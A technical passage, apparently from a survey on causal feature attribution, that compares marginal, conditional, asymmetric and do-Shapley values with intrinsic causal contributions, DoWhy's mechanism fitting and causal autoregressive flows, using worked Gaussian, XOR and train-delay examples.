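| Ignoring arrows (marginal) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditioning on observed values | 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

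In model A, $X_2$ gets an attribution of 0 because two comparisons cancel. The network adds $X_2$, whose value of 1 is above its population mean but below 2, its expected value in model A when $X_1=1$.

*Causal Shapley Values* also splits each attribution into a direct and an indirect part. When $X_1$ joins first in model A, it adds its direct effect of 1 and its indirect effect of 2. When it joins second, $X_2$ is already fixed, so $X_1$ adds only its direct effect. Averaged over the two orders, the direct and indirect parts of $X_1$'s attribution are each 1.

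Data on bike rentals in Washington illustrate the difference. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, which is low for October and high for December. A trained model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values, computed on the assumption that season affects weather, attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently. Few people would dispute that season affects weather rather than the reverse, but most datasets include some relationships whose causal direction is much less obvious.

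### What the data alone can give

The marginal and conditional values in the table are identifiable from the data alone, whichever way the arrow points. The conditional values, 1.8 and 0.2, look more promising as a causal measure because they account for the dependence between the inputs.

The scores in the table show why they fail. Conditioning gives $X_1$ alone a score of 3, as in model A, and $X_2$ alone a score of 1.4, as in model B. No acyclic model gives both scores. If model A is true, the score of 1.4 attributes a change in $X_1$ to $X_2$, even though $X_1$ is the cause of $X_2$. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of age and education. Age affects education, so people with a degree differ in age from people without one, but receiving a degree does not change a person's age.

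The conditional values are right under one causal interpretation. *Causal Shapley Values* considers inputs that affect each other, such as obesity and sleep apnea, and treats the data as the equilibrium of that process. Setting one input then shifts the other just as observing it would. But this interpretation is also a causal assumption, and the Gaussian data in the running example fit it no better than they fit A, B or C.

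### The network's output and the real outcome

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) extends the same formula, there called the do-Shapley value, to outcomes that are not computed by a known function. In the paper's example, a streaming company wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs contribute to whether customers stay. A network's output is the special case in which the function is known.

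They prove that do-Shapley values are the only ones with four properties:

- The contributions add up to the mean outcome when all variables are set to their values, measured from an overall mean of 0.
- A variable gets 0 if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever else is set.
- Two variables get equal contributions if setting either has the same effect alongside every set of other variables.
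- The contributions of any coalition, added together, approximate its joint effect as well as possible in a weighted least-squares sense.

The third property is open to dispute. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. Suppose half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are independent, so the bank accepts a quarter of applicants. Setting either gender or credit to Alice's value reduces the chance of acceptance to 0. Each therefore gets a do-Shapley value of $-1/8$, although the bank never looked at Alice's credit. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure that can hold fixed the fact that no credit check took place. It requires a fitted model that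 can simulate counterfactuals, whereas do-Shapley values require only interventions.

Attributions for the output and for the real outcome can also differ. Suppose a disease $Y$ raises a blood marker $G$, and so does a harmless diet $C$, with $G:=Y+C+U_G$. A network that predicts the disease may learn to output $a(G-C)$, with $a>0$, because subtracting $C$ removes the diet's contribution to the marker. Neither $G$ nor $C$ causes the disease, so both have a do-Shapley value of 0 for $Y$. For the network's output, $C$ gets $-a/2$ when $C=1$ and all means are 0. This is the average of two effects. Setting $C$ alone leaves the expected output unchanged, because $G$ rises by the same amount, while setting $C$ after $G$ lowers the output by $a$. *cc-Shapley* reports a negative value for such a "suppressor" and calls it false. The value is false as a statement about the disease, but it does reflect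 the network's subtraction of $C$.

### Restricting the orderings

Before causal Shapley values were introduced, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) used causal knowledge to restrict the joining orders. The method scores coalitions by conditioning on observed values, but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In model A, the only such order is $X_1$, then $X_2$, so $X_1$ gets 3 and $X_2$ gets $2-3=-1$ at $(1,1)$. In model B, $X_1$ gets 0.6 and $X_2$ gets 1.4.

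When inputs are added in causal order, conditioning and intervention give the same Shapley values if there are no hidden causes. A coalition then never contains an effect without its causes, so observing its members changes the distribution of the remaining inputs exactly as setting them would. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) treats the asymmetric values with conditional and with interventional scores as equivalent when the graph is known. With hidden causes, they can differ. In model C, neither input causes the other, so both orders are allowed, and conditioning gives 1.8 and 0.2 while intervention gives 1 and 1.

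Frye and colleagues do not need a complete graph. In census data, they placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features, such as education and marital status, and did not specify an order within either group. Their network predicted with 85% accuracy whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which amounted to about 3% of accuracy. One would expect this if sex affects income mainly through features such as occupation and working hours, but the method would give the same result if hidden causes linked sex to those features.

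Restricting the orders sacrifices the symmetry property. *Causal Shapley Values* illustrates this with a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the data and the interventions stay the same, but the asymmetric values change to 0 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$. Averaging over all orders avoids this. The asymmetric version may still suit cases with a clear sequence in time, in which people tend to credit the root cause.

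### Why the graph is enough

If there are no hidden common causes, Pearl's rule of deleting the factors of the intervened variables gives the inputs outside the coalition the distribution

$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))=\prod_{j\notin S}p(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of inputs outside $S$, and any parents in $S$ take the values that the intervention gives them. Averaging the known network over this distribution gives the score, so the graph and the data are enough. The version of model A in which the sign of $U_2$ flips with $X_1$, for example, gives the same attributions of 2 and 0.

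Parafita and colleagues make this practical by training a single SCM with the given graph until it reproduces the data, then simulating the interventions in it. This replaces the usual approach of deriving a separate formula for each coalition and fitting models for its terms, which quickly becomes unmanageable. The trained SCM's mechanisms may be wrong, but by the definition of identifiability this cannot change an identifiable score. In their simulations, models that fitted the data distribution better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a linear SCM did worst.

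Jung and colleagues estimate the scores without an SCM. One estimator uses regression, another reweights the observed cases so that they resemble data from an intervention, and a third combines the two and converges to the right value if either part is correct. In simulations with three causes, the combined estimator's rank correlation with the true ranking of the causes was between 0.8 and 1, depending on the graph. For conditional Shapley values, it was between $-0.74$ and 0.52.

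If the analyst knows only a partial causal order, *Causal Shapley Values* groups the inputs whose order is unknown. For each group, the analyst must say whether its members depend on each other through a hidden common cause or through mutual influence. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ form a group in the running example, assuming a hidden common cause gives attributions of 1 and 1, while assuming mutual influence gives 1.8 and 0.2. A partial order is therefore enough to compute attributions only when the analyst adds this assumption. *CAGE* (2024) uses the same approach to measure the importance of features over a whole dataset.

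### Hidden causes and the single-variable check

Suppose an arrow runs from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and a hidden variable may also affect both. Models A and C both fit this description, since the arrow can have zero strength, as it does in C. They produce the same data, but $X_1$ alone scores 3 in A and 1 in C. The graph and the data therefore no longer determine this score, and the attributions to $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be 2 and 0, as in A, or 1 and 1, as in C. One can sometimes still derive bounds.

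With $d$ variables there are $2^d$ coalitions, and the score of each one has to be identifiable. Algorithms can decide from the graph whether any one score is identifiable, but 30 variables give over a billion coalitions. Jung and colleagues gave a sufficient condition that is quick to check: no variable may be linked to one of its direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes. Parafita and colleagues left open the question of a complete criterion and checked each coalition as the calculation reached it, so one failure could void the whole result after hours of computing.

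Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) show in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that if the effect of intervening on each single variable is identifiable from the graph, the score of every coalition is too. This reduces the number of identifiability checks from $2^d$ to $d$.

Their proof uses the known result that an effect is unidentifiable exactly when the graph contains a structure called a hedge. A hedge is two sets of variables, one inside the other, with the members of each set connected by hidden common causes. The intervention fixes at least one variable in the larger set and none in the smaller. In both sets, the arrows lead to the same final variables, which still affect the output after the intervention.

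Suppose the score of some coalition is not identifiable, so there is a hedge. Witter and colleagues show that the hedge's larger set then contains some variable $s$ that belongs to the coalition or that the coalition cuts off from the output. If we intervene on $s$ alone instead of on the coalition, the larger set still contains an intervened variable and the smaller set still contains none. The hidden common causes are unchanged, and the final variables still reach the output because setting fewer variables cuts fewer arrows. The same hedge therefore shows that the effect of $do(s)$ is not identifiable either. So if all single-variable effects are identifiable, the score of every coalition is identifiable too.

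Most of the proof is spent finding $s$, because the standard algorithm adds and removes intervened variables as it searches for a hedge. Witter and colleagues also state the converse, that the do-Shapley values are not identifiable if a single-variable effect is not. Their brief argument is that the score of that variable alone is one of the terms in the sum.

When a network takes every variable as a direct input, the new criterion reduces to the older condition of Jung and colleagues, because the output may depend on how each of the other inputs responds. The new criterion accepts more graphs only when some variables affect the output solely through others. Both conditions use only the graph, but identifiability can also depend on what the network computes. For example, if the output does not depend on $X_2$, the score of $X_1$ is identifiable even when the effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$ is not.

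### Computing the values exactly

The graph can also reduce the work of computing identifiable scores. In a chain $X_1\to X_2\to Y$, setting $X_2$ blocks every effect of $X_1$ on $Y$, so $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ have the same score. Witter and colleagues use this reasoning to group all coalitions into classes, where coalitions in the same class must have the same score. The number of classes $r$ ranges from about $d$ in a chain to $2^d$ when every variable directly affects the outcome.

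Their algorithm starts with the set of all variables and finds the members that still have an unblocked path to the outcome. It removes each of these in turn and repeats the step on each smaller set. They prove that this reaches every class without enumerating all the coalitions. The algorithm then computes one score per class and multiplies it by the combined Shapley weights of the coalitions in the class. The running time grows in proportion to $r$. If $r$ is too large, a sampling version moves from each class to its neighbours, so that every new score comes from a new class. It then passes the results to a standard estimator.

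They applied this to 156 tabular datasets from the TALENT collection and found that $r$ was often far below $2^d$. When the number of computed scores approached $r$, the error was several orders of magnitude smaller than that of the best general-purpose estimators. With $r$ scores, only rounding error remained, while the other estimators were still inexact with $2r$ scores.

These experiments test the arithmetic but not the causal claims. Nobody knew the true graphs, so Witter and colleagues learned one from each dataset and treated the fitted SCM as the truth. The savings may also be small for trained networks. Parafita and colleagues point out that no coalition can be simplified if every variable is a direct input of the model, because nothing blocks a direct arrow. This is usually the case when explaining a network in terms of its inputs.

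### Learning the graph from the data

All these methods take the graph as given. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the data using the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two are independent, or independent given some of the others. The algorithm then looks for common effects. For example, suppose smoking and stress are both linked to coffee drinking. If they are independent overall but dependent among people who drink the same amount of coffee, both arrows must point towards coffee. The algorithm assumes there are no hidden causes.

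A second algorithm estimates the strength of each arrow. Causal SHAP then scores each coalition by intervening on its inputs in the learned graph, assuming linear relationships and Gaussian noise. It multiplies each input's Shapley value by that input's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so that they add up correctly.

The multiplication changes the attributions even when the graph is right. In model B, the total effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 1.4, so their shares are about 0.42 and 0.58. At $(1,1)$ this turns the do-Shapley values of 0.8 and 1.2 into about 0.65 and 1.35. The do-Shapley values already include the effect of $X_2$ on $X_1$, and the extra factor counts it again.

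Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on artificial data in which smoking and stress cause both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking. It assigned coffee a value of 0, while a standard version of SHAP assigned it 1.95. Causal SHAP assigned smoking 5.35, against a target of 5.22. But the target came from SHAP values of a model that never received coffee as an input. A network that does receive coffee as an input may well use it, and an attribution of 0 would not show this. In a second artificial dataset, on heart disease, Causal SHAP assigned diet 0.24 against a target of 0.55, and sleep 2.24 against a target of 3.64.

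A test on two medical datasets measured how well a model predicts as inputs are added from most to least important. Causal SHAP had the best score for separating the classes on both, but its margins of 0.0005 and 0.0008 were far smaller than the spread between runs, which was about 0.02. Even larger margins would be weak evidence about causes, because the test measures how useful the inputs are for prediction.

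Both artificial graphs were also convenient cases, because their common effects determine the direction of every arrow. In general, the PC algorithm returns a class of equivalent graphs, with some links left undirected. For the running example, it returns a single undirected link, which stands for both A and B. If all inputs depend on one another and no conditional independence holds, every causal order remains possible, which gives 120 graphs for five inputs.

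Witter and colleagues use a greedy procedure to pick one graph from the class. This is harmless in a test of computing speed but would make an actual attribution arbitrary. Causal SHAP averages the estimated strengths over the class, and Ng and colleagues leave combining several possible graphs to future work. Averaging the attributions themselves would give 1.4 for $X_1$ and 0.6 for $X_2$ at $(1,1)$. These values are right under neither graph, and they rank $X_1$ first even though $X_2$ comes first in model B.

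A more cautious analyst can compute the do-Shapley values for every graph in the class and report them all. For the running example, this gives either 2 and 0 or 0.8 and 1.2. An attribution that is the same for every graph in the class is identifiable without knowing which graph is true, provided that the discovery algorithm's assumptions hold. If a hidden common cause is possible, the report should also include model C's attributions of 1 and 1.

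## Intrinsic causal contributions, which need the mechanisms as well

A do-Shapley value includes everything that changes when someone sets an input, even if the input normally just passes on what it receives from its causes. Suppose train C waits for train B, and train B waits for train A. Holding up B by ten minutes makes C ten minutes late, and so does holding up A. But if A usually runs late, most of B's delay comes from A, and an operator who wants to know why C is late should look at A. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce the intrinsic causal contribution (ICC), which measures only what each variable adds to what it inherits.

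They also compare a causal system to three authors who write one document in turn. The first drafts some sections and passes the file to the second, who adds more and passes it to the third. If nobody edits the others' sections, one can look up who wrote what. If the later authors also edit the earlier sections, the final text no longer shows each author's contribution, and one has to know what each author did to the version they received. In an SCM, the version received corresponds to the values of a variable's direct causes and the author's own input to the noise variable, and the mechanism combines the two.

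### From inputs to noise variables

The calculation starts by substituting the mechanisms into one another until the output depends only on noise variables. For the adding network, this gives

$$\text{A: } \hat y = U_1+(2U_1+U_2)=3U_1+U_2,\qquad \text{B: } \hat y=(0.4V_2+V_1)+V_2=1.4V_2+V_1 .$$

The next step is to measure how much uncertainty about the output remains for someone who knows some of the noise variables. Let $\psi(\hat Y\mid U_T)$ be this remaining uncertainty when $T$ is the set of inputs whose noise is known. The ICC of input $X_j$, given $T$, is the further reduction from learning the noise of $X_j$ as well:

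$$\mathrm{ICC}_\psi(X_j\to\hat Y\mid T)=\psi(\hat Y\mid U_T)-\psi(\hat Y\mid U_T,U_j).$$

Janzing and colleagues mainly use variance and entropy as measures. With variance, $\psi$ is the remaining variance, averaged over the possible values of the known noise. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy before anyone sees the result and 0 bits afterwards. The mean would not work. As PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a guide to the causal inference library DoWhy, points out, the average of the conditional means is always the overall mean, so every contribution would be 0.

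For the running example, the remaining variances are:

| Noise known | Variance left in model A | Variance left in model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| That of $X_1$ | 1 | 9.8 |
| That of $X_2$ | 9 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In model A, learning the noise of $X_1$ removes 9 of the 10 units of variance and learning the noise of $X_2$ removes 1, so $X_1$ contributes 90% and $X_2$ 10%. In model B, $X_1$ contributes 2% and $X_2$ 98%. The data and the network are the same in both models, so reversing one arrow whose direction the data cannot determine almost completely reverses the attribution.

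The order in which one learns the noise values doesn't matter here because the output is a sum of independent terms, but it does matter for a network that multiplies its inputs. In model A, the output of such a network is $2U_1^2+U_1U_2$, which has variance 9. Learning $U_1$ removes 8 of this variance if it comes first and all 9 if it comes second. Learning $U_2$ removes none if it comes first and 1 if it comes second.

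Janzing and colleagues use the Shapley formula to get one number per input, the Shapley ICC, with $\mathrm{ICC}_\psi(X_j\to\hat Y\mid T)$ as the amount that $X_j$ adds when it joins $T$. In the multiplying network, both inputs had an ACE of zero everywhere, but their Shapley ICCs are 8.5 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$, which add up to the full variance of 9. In linear systems, the Shapley ICC is an ordinary analysis of variance with the noise variables as the factors.

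### Contributions and effects

PyWhy simulated 1,000 cases of the train delays. Train A's delay was the absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation 5, and trains B and C each added the absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The estimated contributions to the variance of C's delay were 8.74 from A, 0.45 from B and 0.35 from C, so about 92% came from A. The exact values are about 9.08, 0.36 and 0.36. C contributes because it adds its own delay. A trained network's output has no noise variable, so its variance is divided among only the inputs.

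An extra minute of delay to A or B has the same effect on C. The contributions differ only because A's own delays vary more. An input can therefore have a large effect but no intrinsic contribution. If a hospital chose treatments by a fixed rule based on initial health, treatment would have an ICC of 0 for the predicted recovery time, even if changing the treatment would greatly change the prediction. A patient deciding between treatments needs to know the effect, while the ICC is more useful for explaining why predictions differ between patients.

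PyWhy's *Estimating intrinsic causal influences in real-world examples* illustrates this with river flow in England. Three rivers meet at the New Jumbles Rock measuring station, and the water then flows on to Samlesbury. Blocking the river at New Jumbles Rock would have a large effect downstream, but the station made only a small intrinsic contribution to the variation at Samlesbury, which is plausible because it mostly passes water on. The calculation assumes independent noise, but PyWhy expects the weather to affect all the stations, so the shares of the three rivers are less reliable.

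In a second example, about cars, the number of cylinders explained a large part of the variation in fuel consumption. Weight and horsepower affect consumption more directly, but most of their variation came from the number of cylinders and the engine's displacement. About a quarter of the variance was attributed to fuel consumption itself, which may partly reflect errors in the fitted model.

### Structure-preserving interventions

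Nobody observes the noise variables or can set them, so calling a quantity defined by them causal needs justification. Janzing and colleagues justify it with an experiment on the observed variables, which they call a structure-preserving intervention.

In model A, an experimenter can measure the contribution of $X_2$ by reading the value $x_1$, drawing a random number $u'$ from the distribution of $U_2$, and setting $X_2$ to $2x_1+u'$. The new value depends on $X_1$ in the same way as the natural one, so the joint distribution of the inputs does not change. But the experimenter now knows the noise value, and because they drew it at random, any statistical dependence between $u'$ and the output must be an effect of $u'$. Here $u'$ accounts for 1 of the 10 units of variance, which is the ICC of $X_2$.

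Ordinary randomization would give a different result. If the experimenter drew $X_2$ from its usual distribution without looking at $X_1$, the two inputs would be independent. The output variance would fall from 10 to $1+5=6$, and $X_2$ would account for 5 of the 6 units. These figures apply to a population in which $X_2$ no longer responds to $X_1$, whereas the ICC applies to the population that produced the data.

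The same procedure works for several inputs at once if the experimenter sets them in causal order. The experimenter has to know the mechanism to compute $2x_1+u'$. The intervention gives the ICC a causal meaning for a given mechanism, but it cannot show which mechanism is right, because a wrong mechanism with the right conditional distribution would also leave the joint distribution unchanged.

### The XOR example

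Janzing and colleagues show with two binary variables that the choice of mechanism can change the Shapley ICC even when the direction of the arrow is known. The XOR operation, written $\oplus$, returns 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss, let $U_Y$ be another one independent of it, and consider two mechanisms for $Y$:

$$\text{XOR model: } Y:=X\oplus U_Y,\qquad\qquad \text{coin model: } Y:=U_Y .$$

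In the XOR model, $Y$ equals $X$ when $U_Y=0$ and the opposite of $X$ when $U_Y=1$. Since the two values of $U_Y$ are equally likely, $Y$ is a fair coin toss whatever the value of $X$. In the coin model, $Y$ does not depend on $X$. In both models, the four combinations of $X$ and $Y$ each have probability $1/4$. Both also fit a graph with an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, if the arrow is allowed to have zero strength in the coin model.

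The entropy of $Y$ that remains is as follows:

| Noise known | XOR model | Coin model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| That of $X$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| That of $Y$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the XOR model, learning $X$ first removes no uncertainty about $Y$, but learning it after $U_Y$ removes 1 bit. The Shapley ICC of $X$ is the average of these, $1/2$ bit, and $Y$'s own noise gets the other $1/2$. In the coin model, learning $X$ removes no uncertainty in either order, so $X$ gets 0 and $Y$'s own noise gets the full bit. The same values apply to a network that takes $X$ and $Y$ as inputs and returns $Y$.

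The data and the graph allow the contribution of $X$ to take any value from 0 to $1/2$ bit. Suppose $Y$ follows the XOR mechanism with probability $\lambda$ and the coin mechanism otherwise, where the choice between them is part of the noise of $Y$. The distribution of the data is the same for every $\lambda$, but the contribution of $X$ is $\lambda/2$ bits.

Experiments on $X$ and $Y$ cannot distinguish these models, because $Y$ remains a fair coin toss in all of them when someone sets $X$ to 0 or 1. The models differ only in their counterfactuals. Suppose that in one case $X$ was 0 and $Y$ was 1. Had $X$ been 1, $Y$ would have been 0 in the XOR model and still 1 in the coin model. An obvious objection is that a measure of contribution should not depend on a difference that no experiment on the observed variables can detect.

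Janzing and colleagues defend the dependence on mechanisms by comparing the XOR model to encryption. Let $X$ be one bit of a text, $U_Y$ one bit of a random secret key and $Y$ the encrypted bit. The encrypted text looks random and is statistically independent of the original, yet anyone with the key can recover every word. It would be strange to say that the writer of the text contributed nothing to it. In the coin model, the sender ignores the text and transmits random bits, so the writer does contribute nothing. A measure that gave the same answer in both cases would miss this difference.

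The argument is convincing for encryption because the key exists, and an observer who sees the text, the key and the encrypted version can tell the XOR model from the coin model. In most datasets, the noise variable stands for everything that nobody recorded, and there may be no such key to find. The difference between $1/2$ bit and 0 can still be meaningful, but an analyst has no evidence for either value beyond the assumed form of the mechanism. The same problem arises with continuous variables, as in the version of model A where the sign of $U_2$ flips with $X_1$.

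The XOR model also shows that Shapley ICC can give an input a nonzero value even if setting that input never changes the output's distribution. Do-Shapley values give such an input 0, and Saha and colleagues claim the same property for Shapley ICC. For the network that returns $Y$, setting $X$ alone leaves the output a fair coin toss, and setting $X$ has no effect once $Y$ is set. The do-Shapley value of $X$ is therefore 0, but its Shapley ICC is $1/2$ bit. The property does hold if one learns the noise values only in causal order.

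### Averaging only over causal orders

The ambiguity in the XOR example comes entirely from learning the noise of $Y$ before that of its cause $X$. Order-based ICC excludes such cases by averaging only over the causal orders of the graph:

$$\mathrm{ICC}^{\mathrm{order}}_\psi(X_j\to\hat Y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal C}\mathrm{ICC}_\psi(X_j\to\hat Y\mid T_\pi^j),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of causal orders and $T_\pi^j$ contains the inputs that come before $X_j$ in order $\pi$. In the XOR example, the only causal order is $X$, then $Y$. $X$ gets 0 and $Y$ gets 1 bit in both models.

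This version does not require the mechanisms, because of a result that Janzing and colleagues prove and Saha and colleagues use for networks. If $T$ contains the first few inputs of a causal order, then

$$\psi(\hat Y\mid U_T)=\psi(\hat Y\mid X_T).$$

If all the causes of the inputs in $T$ are also in $T$, knowing the noise of these inputs leaves the same uncertainty about the output as knowing their values. We can compute the values from the noise. We may be unable to recover the noise from the values, but knowing it would not further reduce our uncertainty about the output, because this noise affects later inputs and the output only through the values and is independent of the noise of later inputs.

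The argument fails if $T$ contains an input without its causes. In model A, knowing $U_2$ leaves a variance of 9, while knowing $X_2$ leaves only 0.2, because $X_2$ also carries a lot of information about $X_1$. Shapley ICC requires the value of 9, which cannot be obtained by conditioning on the observed inputs. Order-based ICC requires only the variance left after observing $X_1$, which is 1, so it is identifiable from the data and the graph if there are no hidden common causes.

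*Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (Saarela and Karvanen, 2026) connects this to an older statistical method, which conditions on the observed variables one at a time and assigns each variable the resulting reduction in the outcome's variance. The split adds up correctly in any order, but a causal interpretation requires further assumptions. If the order is causal and there are no hidden common causes, each part equals the variance-based ICC for that order. In the running example, conditioning on $X_1$ first gives shares of 90% and 10%, and conditioning on $X_2$ first gives 2% and 98%. Both splits describe the same data correctly, and the direction of the arrow determines which one is the ICC.

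If neither of two inputs causes the other, both orders are causal and the split may still depend on the order. Suppose a network multiplies two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Whichever input comes first gets 0 and the other gets 1. Order-based ICC averages the two orders and gives each input $1/2$. When such inputs play a similar role in the question at hand, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to treat them as a group, which here has a joint contribution of 1. This avoids dividing an interaction that belongs to neither input alone, but it doesn't allow the two inputs to be compared.

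Janzing and colleagues discuss the order-based form but prefer the Shapley form, which averages over all orders to give one value per variable without favouring any order. In the encryption example, the text and the key enter the formula in the same way, so it seems arbitrary to give the key all the credit just because it belongs to the later variable. Order-based ICC avoids counterfactual assumptions by ignoring the contribution that the encryption example is meant to show. As with asymmetric Shapley values, adding an arrow of zero strength can also change the result.

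Saha and colleagues regard the two forms as suited to different purposes and see the identifiability of the order-based form as an advantage. It also requires fewer orders, and only one when the inputs form a chain. The order-based form is safer for an analyst who knows the graph but has no good reason to assume a particular kind of mechanism, because the Shapley form needs such a reason even when the graph is beyond dispute.

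### How DoWhy chooses the mechanisms

Computing the Shapley ICC requires a choice of mechanisms, which software often makes automatically. *DoWhy-GCM* (Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension of DoWhy that includes a function for ICC. The user supplies the graph and the data, and can also supply known mechanisms, and the library fits the rest.

PyWhy's *Evaluate a GCM* explains the automatic choice, which depends on the type of variable:

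- A variable without causes in the graph keeps the distribution it has in the data.
- A continuous variable with causes gets an additive noise model, $X_i:=f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i)+U_i$. The library tries several regression methods for $f_i$ and keeps the one with the smallest mean squared error.
- A variable with ordered discrete values gets a similar model in which $f_i$ returns only discrete values.
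- A categorical variable gets a classifier that estimates the probability of each category. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1, which selects a category according to these probabilities.

DoWhy then uses the fitted mechanisms to predict the target from each subset of the noise variables. The car example had five variables, including fuel consumption itself, so it required $2^5=32$ subsets.

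Additive noise is the library's preferred choice partly because the noise is easy to recover by subtracting the predicted value from the actual one. PyWhy's *Types of graphical causal models* warns that the classifier-based mechanism does not usually allow the noise to be recovered and so cannot answer counterfactual questions. It can still be used to compute a Shapley ICC, but the result depends on how the random number selects a category. In the XOR example, an accurate classifier gives both values of $Y$ a probability of $1/2$ whatever $X$ is. If a random number below $1/2$ always selects 0 and a higher one always selects 1, the fitted mechanism is the coin model and $X$ gets a contribution of 0, which would be wrong if the data came from encryption.

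DoWhy can test some of these choices. For an additive noise model, it checks whether the estimated noise is independent of the variable's causes. If $X_2$ were its own noise multiplied by $X_1$, for example, the spread of the estimated noise would grow with the size of $X_1$, and the test could detect this in a large enough sample. PyWhy considers additive noise models fairly robust to such violations in practice, and considers a reversed arrow generally a more serious mistake than an unnecessary arrow.

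The guide's example shows that the tests can reveal little about a reversed arrow. PyWhy simulated a chain $X\to Y\to Z$ with $Y:=2X+U_Y$ and $Z:=3Y+U_Z$, where $X$ and both noise variables were Gaussian with variance 1. DoWhy correctly chose linear regression for both mechanisms, and the independence test found no problem. The test of the graph was uninformative because two of the six possible arrangements of the variables imply the same conditional independences.

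One of these is the reversed chain, $Z\to Y\to X$, which fits the same Gaussian data exactly and would pass the same tests. In the original chain, $X$ contributes about 78% of the variance of $Z$, $Y$ about 20% and $Z$ itself about 2%. In the reversed chain, $Z$ has no causes, so it contributes 100% of its own variance.

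## Causal autoregressive flows, which recover the direction of cause

DoWhy's tests did not detect the reversed chain because all the chain's mechanisms were linear and all its noise was Gaussian. When either condition fails, the data usually contain evidence of an arrow's direction, which an analyst can find by restricting the form that the mechanisms may take.

### Residuals in the two directions

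Suppose we keep the equations of model A, $X_1:=U_1$ and $X_2:=2X_1+U_2$, but make both noise variables uniform between $-1$ and 1. A regression of $X_2$ on $X_1$ gives the coefficient 2, and the residual $X_2-2X_1$ is $U_2$. This residual is uniform between $-1$ and 1 whatever the value of $X_1$, so it is independent of the cause.

The reverse regression gives the coefficient 0.4, as in model B. Its residual, $X_1-0.4X_2$, is uncorrelated with $X_2$ but not independent of it. If $X_2=3$, its largest possible value, $X_1$ must be 1 and the residual $-0.2$. If $X_2=0$, the residual can be anything between $-0.5$ and 0.5. No linear equation with independent noise generates $X_1$ from $X_2$, so among linear models only $X_1\to X_2$ fits. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) cites the general result that a linear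 model with additive noise has no linear counterpart in the reverse direction if the data are non-Gaussian.

This method fails on the Gaussian running example. The reverse residual is again uncorrelated with $X_2$, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so both directions pass the independence test.

A nonlinear mechanism can reveal the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. Take the additive noise model $X_2:=X_1^3+U_2$. If the noise stays between $-1$ and 1, then $X_1$ can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1 when $X_2=0$, but only between 2.96 and 3.04 when $X_2=27$. The spread of $X_1$ depends on $X_2$, so no function of $X_2$ plus independent noise can generate $X_1$. Gaussian noise has no such sharp limits, but the spread still depends on $X_2$. Zhang's lecture on causal discovery, *Practical issues*, adds a wider class of models in which a second function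 transforms the sum of signal and noise. This class includes multiplicative noise, because a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms.

A wider class of mechanisms fits more real cases, but it can also make the direction of cause unidentifiable. In the uniform example, $X_1$ given $X_2$ is uniform over an interval whose width depends on $X_2$. If mechanisms may scale the noise as well as shift it, the reverse direction fits exactly. *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin, 2023) proves a related result for the direct causes of a single variable. Allowing more kinds of mechanism can never enlarge the set of causes that the paper's criterion identifies. The approach restricts only that variable's mechanism and allows hidden common causes among the other variables.

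### An affine flow as a causal model

Location-scale noise models let the cause both shift and stretch the noise. Immer and colleagues show why the stretching matters with a simulated cause-effect pair whose noise varies with the cause. A location-scale model found the right direction with a log-likelihood difference of about 0.155, while an additive model chose the wrong one with a difference of about 0.001, which is hardly better than chance.

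Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, build such models from normalizing flows. In an autoregressive flow, each variable depends on its own noise and on the variables before it in a fixed order. They use the affine form

$$x_j=\exp\!\big(s_j(x_{<j})\big)\,u_j+t_j(x_{<j}),$$

where $x_{<j}$ stands for the earlier variables. The functions $s_j$ and $t_j$ are neural networks, or constants for the first variable. The function $t_j$ shifts the noise and $\exp(s_j)$ stretches it. With $s_j=0$ everywhere, this is an additive noise model. If the order is causal, each line of the flow is the mechanism of one variable.

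To keep the causal reading intact, every layer of the flow must be affine and use the same variable order. Flows usually have several layers, and designers often change the order between them so that all the variables mix. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a stack of affine layers in one order is again affine, so extra layers make $s_j$ and $t_j$ more flexible without changing how the noise enters.

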